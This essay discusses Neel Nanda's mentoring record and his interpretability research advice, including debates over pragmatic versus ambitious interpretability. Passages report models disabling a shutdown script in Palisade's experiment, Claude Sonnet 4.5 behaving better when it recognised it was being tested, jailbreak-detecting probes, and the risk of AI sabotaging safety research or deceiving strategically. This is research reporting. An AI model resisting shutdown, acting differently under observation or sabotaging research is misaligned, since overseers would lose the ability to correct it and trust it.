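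Of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored by July 2025, seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three years he had supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 papers at top conferences. The number of scholars has since risen to about 60, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. One former scholar, Arthur Conmy, runs the applied interpretability team at DeepMind. Another, Joseph Bloom, is Head of Model Transparency at the AI Security Institute, according to MATS's alumni profiles.

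This is a remarkable record for a commitment of about an evening a week, but Nanda had picked these people because they were already good at research. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that the programme as a whole had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, or 5.7 per cent. Nanda chooses his eight scholars after seeing 32 people complete a research sprint. Some, including Conmy and Engels, had several good interpretability papers before he mentored them. Many of his scholars would probably have done well anyway, and it's impossible to tell from his figures how much he added.

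A fairer test would compare Nanda's scholars with people who narrowly missed the final eight. His figures don't include this comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because some of those who missed out also got help. After one round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them write papers from their sprints, and five found other mentors at MATS.

MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* comes closest to a comparison, following 23 of Nanda's trainees through the summer 2026 admissions. Mentors ranked 13 of them (57 per cent) as people they might take, against 19 per cent of all applicants who reached that stage in empirical research. Fourteen of the 23 had fallen short on MATS's general score, which language models help to assign, but mentors still ranked eight of those 14.

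These numbers are encouraging, because Nanda seems to find or train people whom the general score misses. But some of the rankings may be his own, and with only 23 people the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 74 per cent. The numbers also don't separate the effect of his training from that of his selection.

The figures for all MATS alumni are just as hard to interpret. MATS reports that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 work in the field. A year earlier, it reported 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. Richards describes a 2024 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment research, but only 46 per cent of alumni responded. The true share could have been anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent, depending on what the others were doing.

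In 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Research or technical skill was named by 32 alumni, a stronger résumé by 30, professional connections by 24 and a mentor's reference by 21. If those answers are right, a good part of the benefit comes from being known and vouched for, which people don't get from reading Nanda's guides.

Nanda recommends trying research early so that people find out whether it suits them, but career statistics also wouldn't count a discouraging answer as a success. Daniel Tan, for example, entered Nanda's training phase for an earlier MATS cohort convinced that a method based on sparse autoencoders would finally explain language models from end to end. Doing the research made him more pessimistic about the field.

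Nanda also influences people he has never mentored. In *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer trying to decide what to work on draws heavily on his writing, including his list of reasons why interpretability might matter. This shows how far his views have spread, but not whether they lead to better research. If many beginners take their view of the field from one person, they will also share his mistakes.

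### Who needs to hear it

Wiblin had become wary of giving career advice on the show because what helps one listener may harm another. Nanda agreed, and told people to take everything he said "with a mountain of salt". He was more confident in his advice about research, because he had seen enough junior researchers to say something about how to do it, and about emails, because he knew how he reacted to them, but he didn't try to teach anyone to repeat his good timing.

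To limit the harm, Nanda tries to describe two opposite mistakes and then the sensible middle ground. He also warned that people who already do too much of something tend to think they need more of it. A cautious student who has read papers for months may conclude from the interview that they need to learn more first, while someone who drops every project after a week may conclude that you can just do things.

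That warning makes the problem harder, because the listeners who most need the opposite advice are the least likely to notice that they need it. Nanda replied only that people can sometimes tell. The time limits in his written guide are more useful because applying them takes no self-knowledge. Someone still doing tutorials full-time after six weeks has passed his one-month limit, even if they feel unprepared.

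## Choosing and testing research problems, 2025 to 2026

### Explore, understand, distil

A beginner can take a problem from a mentor or a published paper, but still has to work out what is true about it. In April 2025, after supervising more than 20 papers, Nanda described how he does this in two posts, *How I Think About My Research Process* and *My Research Process Key Mindsets Truth Seeking*. After choosing a problem, he divides the work into exploring, understanding and distilling. In part 2 of the 80,000 Hours interview, he explained where people go wrong in each phase.

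The aim of exploring is to learn enough about a problem to form a hypothesis worth testing. In interpretability this often takes more than half of the project. People who don't realise that it is a phase feel they are failing because they have no hypothesis yet. Others fix on one idea too early and get absorbed in it. Nanda prefers quick methods that give him a lot to look at, such as reading a model's written reasoning, over carefully measuring a single number. He wants researchers to ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and to consider other tools if they haven't.

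Understanding means gathering enough evidence to convince oneself that a hypothesis is true or false. The usual mistake is to run many thorough experiments without looking for the one that would settle the question.

Distilling means writing up the result so that other people can follow and believe it. After months on a project, researchers forget how little their readers know and tend to recount everything they did. Nanda tells them to build the paper around the few ideas a reader will remember. He also wants any major limitation in the abstract, because many people read nothing else.

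### A model that resisted being shut down

One investigation by Nanda's team shows the first two phases. Palisade Research had given models a series of easy maths problems and told them partway through that they would soon be shut down. The models could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Writers on AI safety had predicted for decades that capable systems would try to preserve themselves. Nanda thought this might be a real case, while his manager, Shah, thought it was boring.

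Sen Rajamanoharan, a researcher on the team, began by reading the chain of thought that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while working towards an answer. The model sometimes wrote that it had been told to solve ten problems and couldn't do so if it was shut down. At other times it wrote that the shutdown script might be the real puzzle. Rajamanoharan's hypothesis was that two conflicting instructions had confused the model.

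He tested this by changing the prompt. When he told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, resistance fell to zero. In the most informative version, he told the model that after the task the machine would be wiped and a better model would replace it. He asked it to let this happen, and it did. A model trying to survive should have resisted, while one trying only to finish its problems had no reason to.

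The team had expected to need tools that work on activations, but they answered the question by reading and prompting, so they stopped and wrote up the result. Chains of thought can be misleading, though. In another study that Nanda worked on, models comparing two chemical elements sometimes gave contradictory answers when the order of the elements changed, and the order never came up in their reasoning. Rajamanoharan therefore used the reasoning only as a source of ideas and relied on the changed prompts for evidence.

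The result doesn't hold for every model, as Palisade later found that some versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, occasionally resisted even when told that shutdown took priority. Nanda's team suspects that models trained for coding treat the script as another problem to solve, but couldn't examine them to find out.

### Four rules, and why scepticism is one of them

In part 1 of the interview, Nanda summed up his approach to research in four rules: keep methods simple, do the obvious thing first, focus on downstream tasks, and be very sceptical of results. He trained as a mathematician and likes elegant ideas, so the first two rules go against his taste. But every extra component of a method takes work to build and can break, so he wants to keep one only if the results would clearly be worse without it.

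His example for the second rule is Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up until the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. People told Nanda how exciting this was, but few of them had asked whether a prompt could do the same. He suspects that it couldn't quite, but thinks they should have checked.

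A downstream task is an objective test from outside interpretability, such as detecting harmful prompts more accurately than a language model that reads them. Researchers used to score their explanations by how closely they matched the network. For example, they might replace a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much of the performance survived. Nanda no longer knows how to interpret a score like 90 per cent, because the missing part could contain the behaviour that matters. With a downstream task, researchers can check whether a method beats simpler alternatives.

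Scepticism is necessary because most hypotheses are false and researchers want theirs to be true. Nanda gives the example of his paper *A Toy Model of Universality*. He began with a complicated hypothesis about how tiny networks perform group composition, a generalisation of addition that includes combining two rotations of a shape. The evidence seemed good, and he and his co-authors published. A second paper found that they were partly right but had missed several important things. A third found the same about both earlier papers and gave a more rigorous account. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he thinks he believes the third one. These networks were tiny and their task was exactly defined, so explanations of a large language model deserve even more scepticism.

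In another of his examples, David Bau's research group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the old fact were gone. But when a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, such a model could also answer Rome. The edit had drowned out the old fact without deleting it. Someone who used this method on dangerous knowledge could mistakenly think they had removed it when they had only hidden it, and hidden knowledge is easier to recover.

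The rules apply differently to two kinds of project. In a task-focused project, such as the shutdown investigation, researchers want an answer and should stop when a simple method provides it. In a method-focused project, they want to improve a technique, and Nanda accepts that a promising new technique may perform worse than established ones at first. They still need an objective task and well-implemented competing techniques to tell whether theirs is improving.

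### Giving up on full explanations

By 2025 Nanda no longer expected anyone to explain all or most of what a large network computes. One reason is that a full account would have to include many small influences acting at once. When a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it looks up the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone also makes "basketball" more likely, as does the sport's popularity. Another reason is that a safety guarantee requires understanding nearly all of a model, because even if researchers understood 90 per cent of it, deception could still be in the other 10.

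Nanda described the change to 80,000 Hours as going from a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a medium one. He doesn't think interpretability or any other approach can guarantee that a model is honest, and he wants interpretability to be one safeguard among several.

Sparse autoencoders had been the main hope for the ambitious version, and Nanda called them "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024. Their designers wanted components with a clear meaning, but a computer can't optimise for meaning, so they trained for sparsity and hoped that meaning would follow. However, sparser components can be less meaningful. Suppose a model represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". On the word "elephant" both should be active, but activating only "elephant" is sparser, and it already implies the letter. The autoencoder may therefore learn a component for "starts with E, except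 elephant", which is not a natural concept. Later designs reduced this problem.

Autoencoders also miss concepts, even with millions of components, and they take a lot of resources. For one public release, Nanda's team used about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, the 2020 language model.

The team then compared sparse autoencoders with probes on a task that matters to AI companies, detecting harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. The researchers trained detectors on activations to recognise harmful prompts, then tested them on jailbreaks that hadn't been in the training data. Simple linear probes did far better than the sparse autoencoders. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the autoencoders' components were supposed to correspond to real concepts.

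Wiblin put the probes' success rate at 99.9 per cent. Nanda said this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probes detected harmful prompts, not harmful intent in the model. The team also had to remove misleading patterns from its training data, and nobody had yet seriously tried to fool the probes. So the comparison is good evidence that probes beat sparse autoencoders when researchers know what they are looking for and can collect examples, but weaker evidence of how probes would hold up against determined attackers.

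Sparse autoencoders did better when nobody knew what to look for. In an Anthropic experiment, teams competed to discover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won. Nanda still considers them useful for suggesting hypotheses, but thinks the field put too much effort into improving them. A newcomer who spends months making an autoencoder slightly more accurate may improve its score without learning whether the improvement helps with anything.

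### What a company asks before using a technique

A method can win such a comparison and still never reach a product. In part 2 of the interview, Nanda said that the people who decide what goes into a company's leading models care about four things:

- effectiveness: whether it solves a problem they care about;
- side effects: whether it makes the model worse for ordinary users;
- running cost: how much it adds to the expense of each query;
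- implementation cost: how much work it makes for the engineers who run the model.

Academic papers often neglect side effects. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and a monitor catches 99 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, roughly 100 for every real case. Any monitor for rare misuse has this problem.

Probes are cheap to run. A company could use one to flag the most suspicious 1 per cent of cases and have a second language model read only those, cutting the cost of monitoring about a hundredfold. Implementation is harder. Adding a vector to a model's activations takes almost no computation, but someone has to change highly optimised code that many other teams depend on. A filter that reads only the model's text output is much easier to add. Researchers outside the companies can't test all of this, so Nanda advises them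 to produce evidence good enough to persuade a company's safety team to take the work further.

### The December 2025 revision

On 1 December 2025 Nanda and his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which turned these views into a procedure for choosing projects. In the interview, Nanda had accepted downstream tasks with no practical use, as long as they helped to separate true claims from false ones. The team now also wants tasks to contribute to an important goal. Each project should have a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to making advanced AI safe, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

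The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but largely because the model behaved well when it recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The North Star in this example is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress awareness of testing in a current model. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The vector may also have carried ideas related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused the misaligned behaviour. Nanda's team doubts this but says that researchers have to check for it.

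A project can also start from curiosity. For such projects, the team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a task that confirms the insight. Correctly predicting what some change will do to the model is enough. Researchers who can't find such a task should usually move on, and should extend the deadline at most once.

The biggest change for newcomers is in which models to study. Nanda's first guide recommended small ones, and the exercises in his 2025 guide use GPT-2 Small. The team now thinks toy models and GPT-2 Small are too unlike current systems for open-ended exploration, because the findings may be quirks that don't carry over. These models are still good for practising techniques. For research, the team would rather people study how reasoning models work or why deployed models misbehave, where more easy discoveries remain.

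Reading a chain of thought now also counts as a proper method, and researchers should spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before they try anything elaborate. These simpler methods suit people outside the AI companies because they need less computing power. The team often advises early-career researchers not to rely on curiosity alone. Instead, these researchers should pick a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then decide whether to change it. The team suggests research areas in a separate companion post so that readers can adopt the procedure without agreeing on the topics.

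Lindsey's team doesn't work this way. One of its projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The team worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. A two-week limit might have ended the project. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's has unusually good research taste and early access to new models, where there is always something to find. Few newcomers have either, so the limit is sensible for them, though the field will miss some discoveries because of it.

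### The case for ambitious work

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which states his personal views. He compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, when a programmer using a proper debugger may discover several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI will differ from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

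Gao argues that ambitious work does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can disable everything outside a proposed circuit, the set of components said to produce a behaviour, and check whether the model still produces that behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. By the strictest measures Gao can think of, all current methods score zero. His next target is a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

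A commenter on Gao's post added that if developers use a probe to train bad behaviour out of a model, the model may learn to behave badly in ways the probe doesn't detect, whereas someone who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct it directly. This may be the best argument for ambitious work. Another commenter objected that no one can keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for less is already doing pragmatic interpretability.

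Other critics worry about how the new standard will affect the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that requiring researchers to beat simple methods on a metric favors work that improves the metric, whether or not it improves understanding. A commenter on the December post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

Nanda concedes a good deal of this. He told 80,000 Hours that some people should keep working on ambitious reverse engineering, and that he objected only to how many were doing so. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his team call it one bet among several, admit that they disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, and find it hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded. That uncertainty weakens their advice, which depends on how many people already work on each approach.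 But Gao and Nanda agree that researchers need to test their work in ways it could fail, and a newcomer can follow that advice whichever approach they choose.

Nanda doesn't seem to have changed his mind since. According to *Lessons from Neel Nanda*, he said on Google DeepMind's podcast in 2026 that people should be "a bit more realistic" about understanding all the messy details. One of his priorities was getting better at evaluating how aligned a system is.

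### Handing research to AI systems

In mid-2025, Nanda advised getting help with code and concepts from a language model, but borrowing research taste from a mentor. In part 1 of the interview, he said that his latest group of MATS scholars was notably more productive than earlier ones, and he guessed that language models had already sped them up. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes among the field's successes some investigations that are systematic enough for AI agents to carry out.

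Nanda thought AI might already be speeding up interpretability more than it was speeding up work on making models more capable. Coding assistants were better at writing prototypes than at changing old code that thousands of engineers had worked on, and a lot of interpretability research needs only prototypes. It also needs little computing power, which he expected to become the bottleneck once AI made research and programming labour cheap.

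Nanda also warned that a misaligned system might sabotage safety research, which he thought was a bigger problem in areas where results are less objective. He placed interpretability in the middle on objectivity, because it relies on experiments but also requires judgement.

A beginner who delegates to AI agents the short experiments that used to teach people the basics may never learn to spot a bad result. Nanda's proxy tasks make delegating even easier, because an agent can keep trying to improve anything with a clear score. But a high score can mislead. His team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it should lie. This detector would do very well on its test but miss strategic deception. In part 1 of the interview, Nanda suggested that preparing research agendas for automated researchers to carry out was one of the most useful things people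 could do, though he said he hadn't thought about it enough to be confident.
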